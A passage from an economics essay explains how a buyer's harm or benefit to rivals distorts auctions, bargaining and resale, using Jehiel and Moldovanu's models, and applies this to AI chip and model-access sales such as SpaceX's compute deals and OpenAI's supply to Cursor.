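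A reserve price creates a gap in the bids. Suppose the harm is always 0.5 and the reserve is 0.4. A buyer with an own value of 0.3 would pay up to 0.8 to keep the asset from its competitor. But the competitor bids only if its own value is at least 0.4, and then it bids at least 0.9. If the first buyer bid 0.8, it would win only when the competitor hadn't bid, and would then pay 0.4 for an asset that is worth 0.3 to it and that the competitor wouldn't have bought anyway. So buyers with own values below the reserve don't bid, buyers above it bid their own value plus 0.5, and nobody bids between 0.4 and 0.9.

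Fear of the competitor can also make it profitable for the seller to accept less than the asset is worth to it. In an ordinary auction the best reserve is never below the seller's own value. Here a lower reserve makes a sale to the competitor more likely, so both buyers bid more. If the buyers' own values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the harm is 0.5, a seller that values the asset at up to about 0.81 does best with no reserve. Above that point the best reserve jumps to about 0.87.

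Such a seller sells far too often. If it values the asset at 0.25, a sale raises the joint value only if the buyer's own value is more than 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. (Jehiel and Moldovanu give 0.78, but the numbers in their example work out to 0.75.) The seller sells every time, and 56 percent of its sales reduce the joint value. In the 1996 example the seller sold too rarely overall, because it could charge the losers for not selling. When only the winner pays, the seller earns more by making a sale more likely.

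When a buyer benefits from its competitor's win, the reserve instead leads some buyers with different values to bid the same amount. Suppose the benefit is 0.3 and the reserve is 0.5. A buyer with an own value of 0.6 would pay up to 0.6 if the seller would otherwise keep the asset, but only up to 0.3 if its competitor would otherwise buy it. In equilibrium, buyers with own values between about 0.55 and 0.8 all bid 0.5. If two such buyers compete, a lottery decides the winner, so the asset may go to the one that values it less. A buyer with an own value of 0.52 doesn't bid, even though it values the asset above the reserve, because it hopes its competitor will buy.

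The seller can earn as much from an entry fee as from a reserve price if purchases harm competitors, but a suitable reserve price always earns more than an entry fee if purchases benefit competitors by an amount that doesn't depend on the acquirer's own value.

### Open bidding and several assets

In standard auction theory, open and sealed bidding raise the same revenue on average if buyers are alike, are indifferent to risk and have independent private values. Das Varma, whose work Jehiel and Moldovanu describe in their survey, found in 2002 that this fails when buyers care who wins, even under those conditions. An open auction sometimes raises more money, because buyers can see who is left and stay in longer when the rival they most fear is still bidding. The firm that would bid 14 in a sealed auction could stay until 16 against that rival. Open bidding isn't reliably more profitable,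 though, since sealed bidding raised more in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

In the models above, everyone learns the winner's costs after the sale. If they don't, competitors can infer something about those costs from the winning bid, and a firm may change its bid to influence what they believe. Private information also makes collusion harder. According to the survey, Caillaud and Jehiel found in 1998 that bidders who know only their own values may fail to share that information efficiently in a ring, even if they can pay one another. Rings in ordinary auctions don't have this difficulty.

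In *An Optimal Auction with Identity-Dependent Externalities*, Chade and Aseff derive the revenue-maximising way to sell several units to buyers who each want one, and apply it to a shopping centre. A shop will pay more for a place in a centre that draws more customers, and the number of customers depends on which other shops are there. Chade and Aseff find that selling the places one after another, as developers often do, is optimal if the externalities are large enough. This may be because a shop that knows who its neighbours will be doesn't have to base its bid on an average over the possible ones.

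Figueroa and Skreta (2004) also extended the theory of revenue-maximising sales to several assets with externalities, but they assumed that each buyer's private information is a single number. That assumption avoids the hardest part of the 1999 problem, in which a buyer's own value for the asset doesn't reveal how much it would lose if a particular competitor won. In 2005 Jehiel and Moldovanu wrote that the revenue-maximising auction for several different assets was still unknown even without externalities, and they doubted that anyone could find it analytically.

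## Bargaining, resale and side payments without a committed seller

Private information can cause an asset to go to the wrong firm, but this can also happen when everybody knows every value and every harm. Suppose everybody has this information, the seller can no longer commit to announced rules, and anybody may pay anybody else. The Coase theorem suggests that the outcome will be efficient, because the parties could replace any inefficient outcome with one that leaves more to share, and divide the gain so that all of them prefer the change.

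The argument works for changes that need everybody's agreement. But a group can gain from a change that reduces the total if the loss falls on people outside the group. In the patent example, the inventor and firm 3 gain 42.2 from a sale that costs firms 1 and 2 a combined 90.6, and the sale doesn't need those firms' permission.

### Agreements that no group can improve on

Whether a group would gain by abandoning an agreement depends on what the outsiders then do. The alpha-core is the set of agreements that no group can improve on for all its members, assuming outsiders respond in the way worst for the group. This assumption makes groups as cautious as possible about leaving, so if the alpha-core is empty, any version of the core that assumes a milder response is empty too.

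Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that the alpha-core is empty unless some buyer's own value is at least twice the total harm that its purchase would cause. They assume that no purchase benefits a non-buyer and that at least one buyer has a positive own value. They prove the result by going through every kind of agreement and finding a group that can do better.

Suppose first that the seller keeps the asset. If nobody pays anything, the seller and any buyer with a positive own value would both gain by trading. If the buyers are paying the seller not to sell, they can save money by agreeing among themselves not to buy, since the seller can't force any of them to take the asset. If one buyer is paying the others and the seller gets nothing, that buyer can stop paying them and offer the seller a smaller sum not to sell.

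Now suppose that buyer *i* gets the asset at price *p*. If *i* or the seller is also paying other buyers, the two of them can go ahead with the sale and keep the money. The other buyers won't contribute either, because the worst that can happen if they all refuse is the sale itself. So *p* is the only payment. Let H be the total harm that *i*'s purchase does to the others. The price has to satisfy two conditions:

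- *p* must be at least H, or the other buyers could pay the seller more than *p* not to sell.
- v_i − p must be at least H, or the other buyers could pay *i* more than its profit not to buy.

Adding the two gives

v_i ≥ 2H.

The deal is efficient if *v_i* is at least H, but stable only if *v_i* is at least 2H. The harmed firms can offer the same bribe to either side, so each side must gain enough from the deal to refuse the bribe.

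The other condition in the proof is that the price must be at least what the seller could get from any group consisting of another buyer, *j*, and firms that would rather see *j* win than *i*. If *j* acts alone, it will pay v_j + d_ij, its own value plus the harm it avoids.

Suppose firm 1 values an asset at 10 and its purchase would cost firm 2 a loss of 4. Firm 2 values the asset at 3 and its purchase would harm nobody. Selling to firm 1 is efficient, with a joint value of 6 against 3 for a sale to firm 2. The price must be at least 4 so that firm 2 can't pay the seller to refuse, and at most 6 so that firm 2 can't pay firm 1 to withdraw. But firm 2 would pay up to 7 for the asset itself, so no price is stable. If firm 2 valued the asset at only 1, any price from 5 to 6 would be. (Jehiel and Moldovanu write that their two conditions guarantee a stable agreement. This example meets both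 and has none, because they leave the upper limit on the price out of the second condition.)

This result depends on side payments. According to Jehiel and Moldovanu's survey, Ranger found in 2005 that a type of ascending auction with externalities always ends in the core, but his version of the core doesn't allow bidders to compensate one another.

### A cycle of deals over the patent

In the patent example, a sale to firm 3 would be stable only if firm 3's own value were at least 181.2, but it is 42.2. A sale to firm 1 or 2 isn't stable either, because firm 3 would pay the inventor more. Any deal therefore leaves some group with a reason to make another one. The following three deals form a cycle.

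| Deal | Inventor | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Firm 3 buys the patent for 21 | +21 | −45.3 | −45.3 | +21.2 |
| B: Firms 1 and 2 each pay the inventor 25 not to sell | +50 | −25 | −25 | 0 |
| C: Firms 1 and 2 each pay firm 3 10 not to buy | 0 | −10 | −10 | +20 |

The inventor and firms 1 and 2 all prefer B to A. All three firms prefer C to B, because firms 1 and 2 pay less and firm 3 gets something. The inventor and firm 3 prefer A to C, because the inventor gets 21 instead of nothing and firm 3 gets 1.2 more. None of these groups needs to worry about the outsiders' response. In the move from B to C, for example, the only outsider is the inventor, which can't force anyone to buy.

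Deals B and C are both efficient among the firms and the inventor, each with a joint value of zero, while A has a joint value of −48.4. Even though everyone knows this, the inventor and firm 3 prefer A to C because they don't bear the harm.

An empty core means that some group would have preferred to sign something else, whatever the parties agree, but it doesn't predict what they will agree. In practice, bargaining ends when parties sign an enforceable contract, and the result then depends on who signed first. The four parties could settle on C if they all signed a contract that nobody could leave without everyone's consent.

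Jehiel and Moldovanu give the example of a contract for a high-speed railway between Seoul and Pusan, worth several billion dollars. The bidders were a Japanese consortium led by Mitsubishi, Germany's Siemens, and GEC-Alsthom, a French and British joint venture. South Korea insisted that the winner transfer technology to local firms, so the winner would help create a fourth competitor. The Europeans had newer technology to transfer, but they feared that a Japanese win would help the Japanese develop something better. The German and French governments urged Siemens and GEC-Alsthom to bid together and share the profits, but both refused. The case shows that firms with an obvious reason to make a deal sometimes don't, but it is weak evidence for an empty core because a firm that expects to win has a simpler reason to refuse.

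### Deals that leave somebody out

Even a group that wants to cooperate may not know what its members stand to gain, as with the inefficient bidding rings that Caillaud and Jehiel studied. An ordinary ring has to find the member that values the asset most and keep the price down. When a purchase harms the other members, the ring also has to decide whether anyone should buy at all. Cooperation is probably difficult partly because a member who expects payment for standing aside has a reason to exaggerate what it is giving up.

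Contracts between two parties that affect a third can be inefficient even when everyone has full information. Ilya Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) studies a party, such as a supplier, that offers separate contracts to several others. Suppose a supplier has a cheap new component for two competing firms. If neither firm buys it, each earns 10. If one buys it, that firm earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both buy it, competition makes them pass the savings on to customers, and each earns 9 before paying the supplier.

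The supplier publicly offers both firms the component at a price of 5. A firm that buys is left with 4, and a firm that refuses while the other buys also gets 4, so both may as well accept. The supplier earns 10, but the three parties together end up with 18, compared with 20 without the component. The supplier profits because each sale lowers what the other firm would earn by refusing. Segal showed that when offers are public, this effect on those who refuse causes all of the inefficiency. If a firm that refused earned 10 whatever its competitor did, the supplier would have to pay the firms for both to accept, so it wouldn't sell to both. When offers are secret, the inefficiency comes instead from the harm buyers do to one another, because a firm can't see what the supplier has sold to its competitor.

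A committed seller would do better here by announcing that if one firm refused to pay, it would sell to the other. Each firm would then pay up to 6 for the component to stay off the market, which gives the seller 12 and avoids the waste. The supplier in Segal's model can't make its offer to one firm depend on the other's answer, so it can threaten a firm only by actually selling to its competitor.

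### Waiting for someone else to buy

Most theories explain long negotiations by private information, for example that a union strikes to show that it can hold out. *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) shows that the harm a sale does to non-buyers can cause delay even when no one has private information. One of its examples is the sale of Olympic broadcasting rights. *Variety*, as quoted by *The Economist*, estimated that the 1994 Winter Games on CBS cost Fox $3 million in advertising revenue, ABC $8–10 million and NBC $12–14 million.

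In their model, the seller has a fixed number of rounds before a deadline. In each round it meets one buyer at random and either names a price or waits. If the buyer accepts, the game ends. If no buyer has accepted by the deadline, the seller keeps the asset. Delay does not in itself reduce anyone's payoff.

Suppose firms 1 and 2 each value the asset at 11 and firm 3 values it at 10. Firms 1 and 2 would each lose 6 if firm 3 bought it, but only 1 if the other did. Firm 3 doesn't care who else buys. We can solve the game by working backwards from the deadline.

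In the last round, a buyer knows that nobody else will get the asset if it refuses, so it pays only its own value. The seller sells to whichever firm it meets, at an average price of 10.67.

With two rounds left, firm 1 risks a loss if it refuses, because firms 2 and 3 would each have a one-third chance of buying in the last round. Its expected loss is 7/3, or 2.33, so it will pay up to 13.33, as will firm 2. The seller sells to either of them but not to firm 3, which would still pay only 10.

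With three rounds left, firm 3 will get the asset only if the seller meets it in every remaining round. Firm 1 is less afraid of that outcome, so it will pay less. The table shows how this continues.

| Rounds left | Most that firm 1 or 2 will pay | What the seller expects if it waits | Seller sells to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00 | 0 | Any firm |
| 2 | 13.33 | 10.67 | Firm 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 12.89 | 12.44 | Firm 1 or 2 |
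| 4 | 12.59 | 12.74 | Nobody |

With four rounds left, the seller expects more from waiting than either firm will pay. With five left, both sides know there will be no trade in the next round, so they face the same choice as with four, and the seller waits again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so if there are a hundred rounds, nobody trades in the first 97.

Either firm 1 or firm 2 could end the wait by offering 12.75, but each hopes the other will buy, because it would then lose only 1. Two incumbents facing a newcomer free ride in the same way. The seller is waiting for the threat of firm 3 to become more serious.

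The delay causes no direct loss, but it leaves a 1 in 27 chance that the seller will meet firm 3 in each of the last three rounds and sell to it. That sale would have a joint value of −2, compared with 10 for a sale to firm 1 or 2, so the expected loss is 12/27, or 0.44. The parties could avoid the loss if firm 2 contributed to firm 1's purchase at the start, but in this model the seller deals with one firm at a time.

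Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that, for almost all payoff values, a long negotiation of this kind takes one of two forms. Either nobody trades until a few rounds before the deadline, or the seller makes acceptable offers to one particular buyer in almost every round, and that buyer almost certainly gets the asset. With two buyers there is no long delay, and the buyer with the higher limit wins, as in an auction. Without externalities, the buyer with the highest own value always gets the asset.

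With three or more buyers, the seller may not favour the most efficient one. Suppose three firms value an asset equally. Firm 1 would lose 4 if firm 2 bought it, firm 2 would lose 1 if firm 1 did, and firm 3's purchase would harm nobody. Selling to firm 3 would be most efficient, but the seller holds out for firm 1, which will pay the most because it fears that firm 2 might buy close to the deadline. The asset then goes to firm 1 without delay, and firm 2 loses 1.

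In *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, Montero (2021) studies players who form groups by bargaining. She finds that they agree without delay if any set of groups profits from merging, but that the groups they form are not always efficient.

### How long the waiting lasts

Waiting for 97 rounds is plausible only if the parties don't mind waiting. Suppose instead that the rounds follow each other quickly and that everyone discounts the future at 5 percent a year. In the example above, a seller that reaches the last three rounds expects 12.74, and firms 1 and 2 each expect to lose 1.59. If the wait until then reduces the present value of these amounts by a factor *x*, the seller waits as long as

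12.74x > 11 + 1.59x,

where the right-hand side is the most that firm 1 or 2 will pay today. The inequality holds as long as *x* is above about 0.987, which corresponds to a wait of about three months.

In a single round about three months before the deadline, the seller will sell to firm 1 or 2 if it meets either. If it meets firm 3 instead, it waits until the last three rounds. The seller also waits for about four months before that single round. Earlier waits are shorter, and a seller that starts more than about fifteen months before the deadline sells almost at once, for about 12. Halving the interest rate would double all of these times.

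In this example the pauses die out if the deadline is far enough away, but in some other cases they don't. *Cyclical Delay in Bargaining with Externalities* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) removes the deadline. For some patterns of harm, long periods of waiting then alternate with short periods of activity in every equilibrium in which players remember only a limited part of the past. The seller can't wait for ever, because a distant payment is worth little today, but it won't sell at every opportunity either.

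When bargaining has a deadline, delay can occur whether a purchase harms or benefits those who don't buy. Without a deadline, Jehiel and Moldovanu find that benefits cause no delay in equilibria where players have limited memory and do not randomize.

### Selling and reselling

So far, we have assumed that the buyer can't resell the asset. Resale gives the parties a chance to correct an inefficient sale, but Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights*, find that the asset may still end up with the wrong owner. They also find that the first owner's identity doesn't affect who the final owner is. These results support only half of a common reading of the Coase theorem, which is that a government needn't worry about who first gets a licence because it will end up with the right firm anyway.

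In each round, the asset's current owner can make an offer to any group of firms. The offer may include a sale and payments from firms that aren't buying. If any firm in the group refuses, the round ends. At the deadline, the current owner has to use the asset. Nobody can make promises about later rounds, including a promise not to resell.

The survey illustrates this with four firms. The table shows each firm's gain or loss according to who holds the asset at the end.

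| Final holder | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Firm 2 | −1 | 10.1 | −1 | −2 | 6.1 |
| Firm 3 | −2 | 0 | 9 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Firm 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 7 | 6.0 |

Firm 1 is the efficient holder. To see who actually ends up with the asset, consider the last round in which anyone can trade.

- If firm 1 owns the asset, it sells to firm 2 for 10.1. After its own loss of 1 it has 9.1, which is more than the 6.5 from keeping the asset.
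- If firm 2 owns it, it sells to firm 3 for 10, which is firm 3's own value plus the 1 it would lose if firm 2 kept the asset. Firm 4 adds 1, because it prefers firm 3 to firm 2. Firm 2 gets 11 instead of 10.1.
- If firm 3 owns it, it sells to firm 2 for 10.1, and firm 1 adds 1 to see the asset leave firm 3. After its own loss of 1, firm 3 has 10.1 instead of 9.
- If firm 4 owns it, it sells to firm 3 for 10 and loses 1, which leaves it with 9 instead of 7.

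With one round left, the final owner depends on the first owner. An asset that starts with firm 1 or 3 ends with firm 2, and one that starts with firm 2 or 4 ends with firm 3.

An additional round changes this. Suppose firm 2 owns the asset with two rounds left. If it waits, it will get 11 by selling to firm 3, and firm 1 will lose 2. If firm 1 owned the asset instead, it could get 9.1 in the last round. Firm 1 will therefore pay up to 11.1 for it now, which is more than firm 2 gets by waiting. Firm 2 sells for 11.1 and buys the asset back for 10.1 in the last round. In effect, firm 1 has paid firm 2 1 to stop the asset from going to firm 3. Firm 4, if it is the owner, also sells to firm 1 or firm 3 for 11.1, and firms 1 and 3 gain nothing by selling early. Whoever owns the asset with two rounds left, firm 2 ends up with it, so the same is true for any longer period. (The survey describes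 a slightly different chain of sales, which doesn't quite fit its own numbers, but firm 2 is the final owner in both.)

The first owner still ends up richer. With two rounds left, any of the four firms would have a payoff of at least 9.1 if it owned the asset and at most zero if it didn't. Jehiel and Moldovanu's result covers who uses the asset but doesn't extend to who gets the money.

### Why nobody pays firm 1 to keep the asset

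Firm 2's ownership costs firms 3 and 4 a total of 3, while firm 1 gains only 2.6 by selling to firm 2. Firms 3 and 4 could therefore pay firm 1, say, 2.8 to keep the asset, and all three would be better off.

Firms 3 and 4 don't pay firm 1 to keep the asset because firm 1 can't commit to keeping it. If they paid in an early round, firm 1 would take the money and sell to firm 2 later. If firm 1 waited until the last round to ask for the money, they would refuse, because there would be no time left to sell to firm 2 and firm 1 would have to keep the asset anyway.

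The inventor who was paid not to sell a patent could solve the same problem by giving it to a firm that would never sell, but here the efficient owner is the one tempted to sell.

Jehiel and Moldovanu conclude that it may be better to allocate the asset efficiently at the start and then restrict resale, as governments did by banning the resale of spectrum licences. In the example, giving the asset to firm 1 and banning resale yields a joint value of 6.5, compared with 6.1 when resale is allowed. But the ban helps only if the government picks the right firm. If it chose firm 3, the joint value would be 6.0 with the ban and 6.1 with resale. A government that knows little about the firms' costs may therefore do worse with a ban than without one.

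### What a veto does, and what it costs

Jehiel and Moldovanu show that resale leads to the efficient outcome if every agent can veto every change of ownership. Suppose firm 1 owns the asset and wants to sell it to firm 2 for 10.1. It would now have to pay firm 3 at least 1 and firm 4 at least 2 for their consent. That would leave it with at most 6.1 after its own loss of 1, so it keeps the asset.

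If firm 2 owns the asset, it can sell to firm 1. Firm 1 will pay 7.5, which is its own value plus the 1 it loses while firm 2 is the owner. Firm 3 will add 1 and firm 4 will add 2, for a total of 10.5, which is 0.4 more than firm 2 gets by keeping the asset. Neither firm 3 nor firm 4 can leave the other to pay, because the sale goes ahead only if everyone accepts. If firm 3 or firm 4 owns the asset instead, it gains 0.5 by selling to firm 1.

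The veto makes the owner pay for every harm a sale causes and lets the owner charge for every benefit. The owner's gain from a sale therefore equals the change in joint value, so the owner makes only sales that raise that value.

This depends on the owner making take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the other firms can make demands, each can hold up the sale. The move from firm 2 to firm 1 creates only 0.4 to share among four firms, so it fails if firm 4 insists on keeping 0.5. Even a firm with nothing at stake can do this. Firm 2 neither gains nor loses when firm 3 sells to firm 1, but it could still demand a share of the 0.5 in return for its consent. Hold-up gets worse with more firms, and it is why few markets give every competitor a say in every sale.

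Requiring only a majority to consent would reduce hold-up but again allow uncompensated harm. If a sale needed the consent of three of the four firms, firm 1 could sell to firm 2 by compensating firm 3 for its loss of 1. Firm 1 would have 8.1 left, and firm 4 would lose 2 and receive nothing.

A narrower rule would give a veto only to the firms that a sale harms. It would protect firm 4 without giving firm 2 a say over sales that don't affect it. But the owner would have to prove which firms a sale harms, and a firm that would gain from the sale might claim to be a victim to get paid. Also, if firms that benefit from a sale have no veto, they can refuse to contribute to it. Firm 2 could not make firms 3 and 4 help pay for its sale to firm 1, and without their contribution of 3 it would keep the asset.

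### When inefficiency persists

The resale model has a deadline and a single asset, and only the owner can make offers. Gomes and Jehiel (2005), in *Dynamic processes of social and economic interactions*, drop all three restrictions. Their model has a set of possible states, such as who owns which assets or which firms have merged, and a rule that specifies whose approval is needed to move from one state to another. In each period, one agent, chosen at random, can propose a move and payments to those who must approve it. As before, nobody can sign a long-term contract.

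The starting point does not matter in the long run if the agents are patient enough. The outcome may be inefficient however long they bargain. An earlier version by Jehiel and Gomes gives examples in which the agents cycle between states and never settle, as the inventor and the three firms might with their deals over the patent.

Gomes and Jehiel also show that the process leads to an efficient state in the long run if that state is externality-free, meaning that no group can leave it in a way that hurts somebody whose approval the group doesn't need. Firm 1's ownership in the four-firm example is not externality-free, because firms 1 and 2 can move the asset to firm 2, which harms firms 3 and 4. In an ordinary house sale, the best buyer's ownership usually is externality-free, since the neighbours lose little if that buyer sells the house on.

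The condition requires less than a universal veto. People need protection only against moves away from the efficient state, so the rule could let them block those moves and allow all other sales. But whoever writes the rule must already know which state is efficient.

### What better bargainers could fix

Better information would remove some of these obstacles. If the bidders in a ring could verify one another's values, they would no longer have to guess who should buy. The impossibility result that Jehiel and Moldovanu proved in 2001 applies only when agents have private signals. More trustworthy communication might also help firms coordinate on the better of two equilibria.

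Greater sophistication wouldn't stop the cycle of deals over the patent, the long wait before the deadline or the resale to firm 2, because the agents in those models already know everything and never make mistakes. More sophisticated bargainers would be quicker than real firms to find the profitable deal that leaves somebody out. Patience doesn't reliably help either, because the waiting periods in the negotiation example get longer as the interest rate falls.

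The agents cannot make promises about the future that others can enforce. If firms 3 and 4 could pay firm 1 for a binding contract not to sell, they could block a sale, and the asset would stay where it does the most good. They would need the right to sue, so that firms 1 and 2 could not cancel the contract between themselves. Firms 3 and 4 would also have to agree on how to divide the cost. Firm 1 wants at least 2.6 and the two of them would together pay at most 3, so either could prevent the deal by insisting on paying too little. Enforceable promises therefore make the efficient outcome possible but do not guarantee it.

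They also protect only those who can take part in the bargaining. A perfect agreement between the inventor and the three firms in the patent example would keep the patent out of use, even though a sale would help consumers more than it would hurt the firms and the inventor. Consumers could in principle pay for the sale to go ahead, but there are too many of them to organise, and each would rather let the others pay.

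## Chips and model access sold to rivals

AI developers mainly need to buy computing power, which comes from specialised chips, and access to other companies' AI models. They often buy these from a competitor, or from a supplier that also serves their competitors. Either purchase can hurt someone outside the deal. A developer with more computing power can train better models and take its competitors' customers, and a government may fear what another country will do with the same chips.

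The regulators and companies in the cases below don't describe their decisions in terms of allocative externalities. Applying the theory to these sales is an inference, and the sales fit it only loosely.

| Assumption | Chips | Access to a model that its owner runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only one buyer can have the asset | Each chip serves one user at a time, but a maker sells many | Many customers can use the same model at once |
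| Nobody can limit the harm by contract | Sellers and governments can set conditions, but these are hard to check after delivery | The owner can set terms of use, look for violations and cut off access |
| The seller can commit to what it announces | The American government changed its export rules twice in 2026 | OpenAI dropped a cut-off that it had announced |
| No outsider can block a sale | Two governments can | Usually only the owner can refuse |
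| The seller suffers no harm | True of some chip makers | Often false, because model owners sell competing products |

### What a seller can take back

A chip is rival in use, meaning that one company's use of it leaves less for others. When factories can't meet demand, each chip that goes to one developer is unavailable to the rest. The maker has little control over chips after delivery.

A hosted model stays on its owner's computers. Customers send it requests over the internet and usually pay by use, so the owner can serve many competitors at once and stop serving any of them. An owner that lets people download the model gives up this control. Every request uses computing power, which limits how much hosted access the owner can provide. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tightened its usage limits when demand outgrew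 its computers, then relaxed them as soon as it announced a deal to rent a data centre from SpaceX.

A customer who has been cut off can still use the answers it saved from the model to train a competing model, a practice called distillation.

Renting out computing power falls between selling chips and selling model access. Each chip serves one customer at a time, but the owner can end the rental. When the start-up Reflection rented chips from SpaceX, either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

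### Selling to both competitors

A supplier that can sell the same input to several competitors has to decide whether to sell it to one or to all of them. Suppose two developers could use a new input. If only one has it, that developer gains 3 and the other loses 4. If both have it, they compete away the benefit and neither gains anything.

If the supplier sells to only one of them, each will pay up to 3 + 4 = 7, because a developer that doesn't buy will face a competitor that did. If it sells to both, each will pay up to 4 to avoid being the only one without the input, so the supplier collects 8.

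| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Supplier | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer 1 buys it alone for 7 | −4 | −4 | +7 | −1 |
| Both buy it for 4 each | −4 | −4 | +8 | 0 |

Each developer ends up 4 worse off than if the input didn't exist, whichever way the supplier sells it. The supplier's revenue is therefore the joint value plus 8, so the supplier earns more from whichever sale has the higher joint value. If having the input alone were worth 5 instead of 3, an exclusive sale would have a joint value of 1 and bring in 9. The table leaves out the developers' customers, who probably gain most when both developers have the input and have to compete for them.

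Posting a price of 4 may not work, because a developer that expects the other to refuse would gain only 3 by buying. If both expect this, neither buys. The supplier can avoid the problem by making each developer one offer in turn. If the first buys, the second will pay 4 to catch up. If the first refuses, the second will pay 3 to have the input alone, and the first will lose 4. The first developer therefore pays 4 as well.

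The supplier doesn't need the commitment power that the patent owner needed in order to charge firms for not selling. If a developer refuses, the supplier sells to the next customer, which it wants to do anyway. A committed seller could also collect 8 here by selling to nobody and threatening to sell to the competitor of any developer that didn't pay, but an ordinary supplier would take the 8 and then sell the input as well.

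Exclusivity is harder to promise. After developer 1 has paid 7 for it, developer 2 will still pay up to 4 for access, and if the supplier accepts, developer 1 gains no advantage. Unless the contract prevents the second sale, developer 1 won't pay more than 4.

If supplying the input costs more than 1 per sale, the supplier earns more by selling to one developer than to both. Selling to everyone is therefore more attractive to the owner of a hosted model, which is already built, than to a chip maker, which must manufacture each chip it sells. But chip makers also sell to many competing developers, perhaps because no single developer could use or pay for their whole output.

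### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A supplier that competes with its customers has to subtract its own losses from what they pay. If the supplier in the example would lose 8 for each developer that had the input, it would do better not to sell. An exclusive sale would bring in at most 7 and cost it 8, and selling to both developers would bring in at most 8 and cost it 16.

That changes if the developers can buy something similar elsewhere. If the supplier would lose 7 for each developer that used a substitute, refusing to sell saves it only 1 per developer. The developers will also pay less, because they could use the substitute if the supplier refused. Both the supplier's saving and the price developers will pay depend on the difference between this input and the next best one.

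SpaceX sells computing power to its competitors in AI. In February 2026 it merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, Google $920 million and Reflection $150 million. Together these three companies, which all build their own models, pay about $28 billion a year.

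The sale helped a competitor almost at once, as Anthropic's looser usage limits show. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months earlier. SpaceX may have judged that the rent was worth more than the customers Grok would lose. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* offers another explanation, that SpaceX may be giving up the race to build the best models. It would then have little to lose by supplying its former competitors. Musk denied that weak demand for Grok had left him with spare capacity, and said that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre would serve only Grok and SpaceX's other products. But according to eWeek, the Reflection contract draws entirely on Colossus 2.

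Google rents computing power from SpaceX, but it also designs its own AI chips and rents them to other developers, including Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's Gemini. A stronger Anthropic would probably take some business from Google, but refusing to rent it chips might not prevent this, because Anthropic could rent them elsewhere, as its SpaceX contract shows.

Chip makers can also have a stake in which of their customers succeed, even if they don't build a competing model themselves. Axios describes Reflection as "Nvidia-backed", so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gains if Reflection does well against Nvidia's other customers.

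None of these contracts is an auction, and the prices don't show how much each tenant pays to keep up with the others. Anthropic might pay the same if it had no competitors, because its customers want more than its own computers can provide.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that uses AI models from several companies. OpenAI supplied it with models for nearly four years. SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion in a deal that closed on 14 August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was a coding tool that could compete with those of Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which makes Codex.

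Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

The tool and its users were the same, and only the owner had changed. This is an example of an identity-dependent externality, although OpenAI didn't explain its decision as a response to competition. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. After Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken its contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies were now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that it needed to be sure customers used its upcoming model, Astra, as agreed.

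The research firm IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision also turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex. The two explanations, breach of terms and competition, are hard to separate because a customer that breaks the terms by training its own model on OpenAI's answers does OpenAI more harm if it is also a leading developer of models. The same new owner would therefore raise both concerns.

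OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new cut-off date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of the models and their outputs.

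If those protections work, this case contradicts the assumption that nobody can limit the harm by contract. OpenAI could sell to a competitor it feared because it could restrict what that competitor did with the purchase. Selling the patent to firm 3 would likewise have been harmless if firm 3 had been able to promise not to expand. But OpenAI had objected in August that Musk's companies broke their contracts, so a stricter contract answers the objection only if OpenAI can detect violations. OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies' teams but did not explain what they had done.

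There are other possible reasons for the reversal. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The technology site TechCrunch, cited by Clubic, speculates that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX may hope to rent OpenAI computing power, but neither guess is confirmed.

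The reversal could suggest that OpenAI could not commit to its threat. A supplier that refuses to sell loses sales, so its customer may expect it to give in. But OpenAI may not have meant its notice as a threat. Giving notice before the cancellation period lapsed let it keep talking with the other company without losing a right it might need later.

The threat was also weak because, as Constantin points out, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices. The refusal would have made the models less convenient to use in a competitor's product, but it would not have excluded them.

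### Two vetoes over the H200

When Nvidia sells chips to China, most of the harm that people fear would fall on parties other than Nvidia and its buyers. The American government limited these sales in 2022 because of what China might do with the chips. In the basic model, a party that fears a sale has to pay the seller not to make it. Here, the law instead requires the seller to get the American government's consent.

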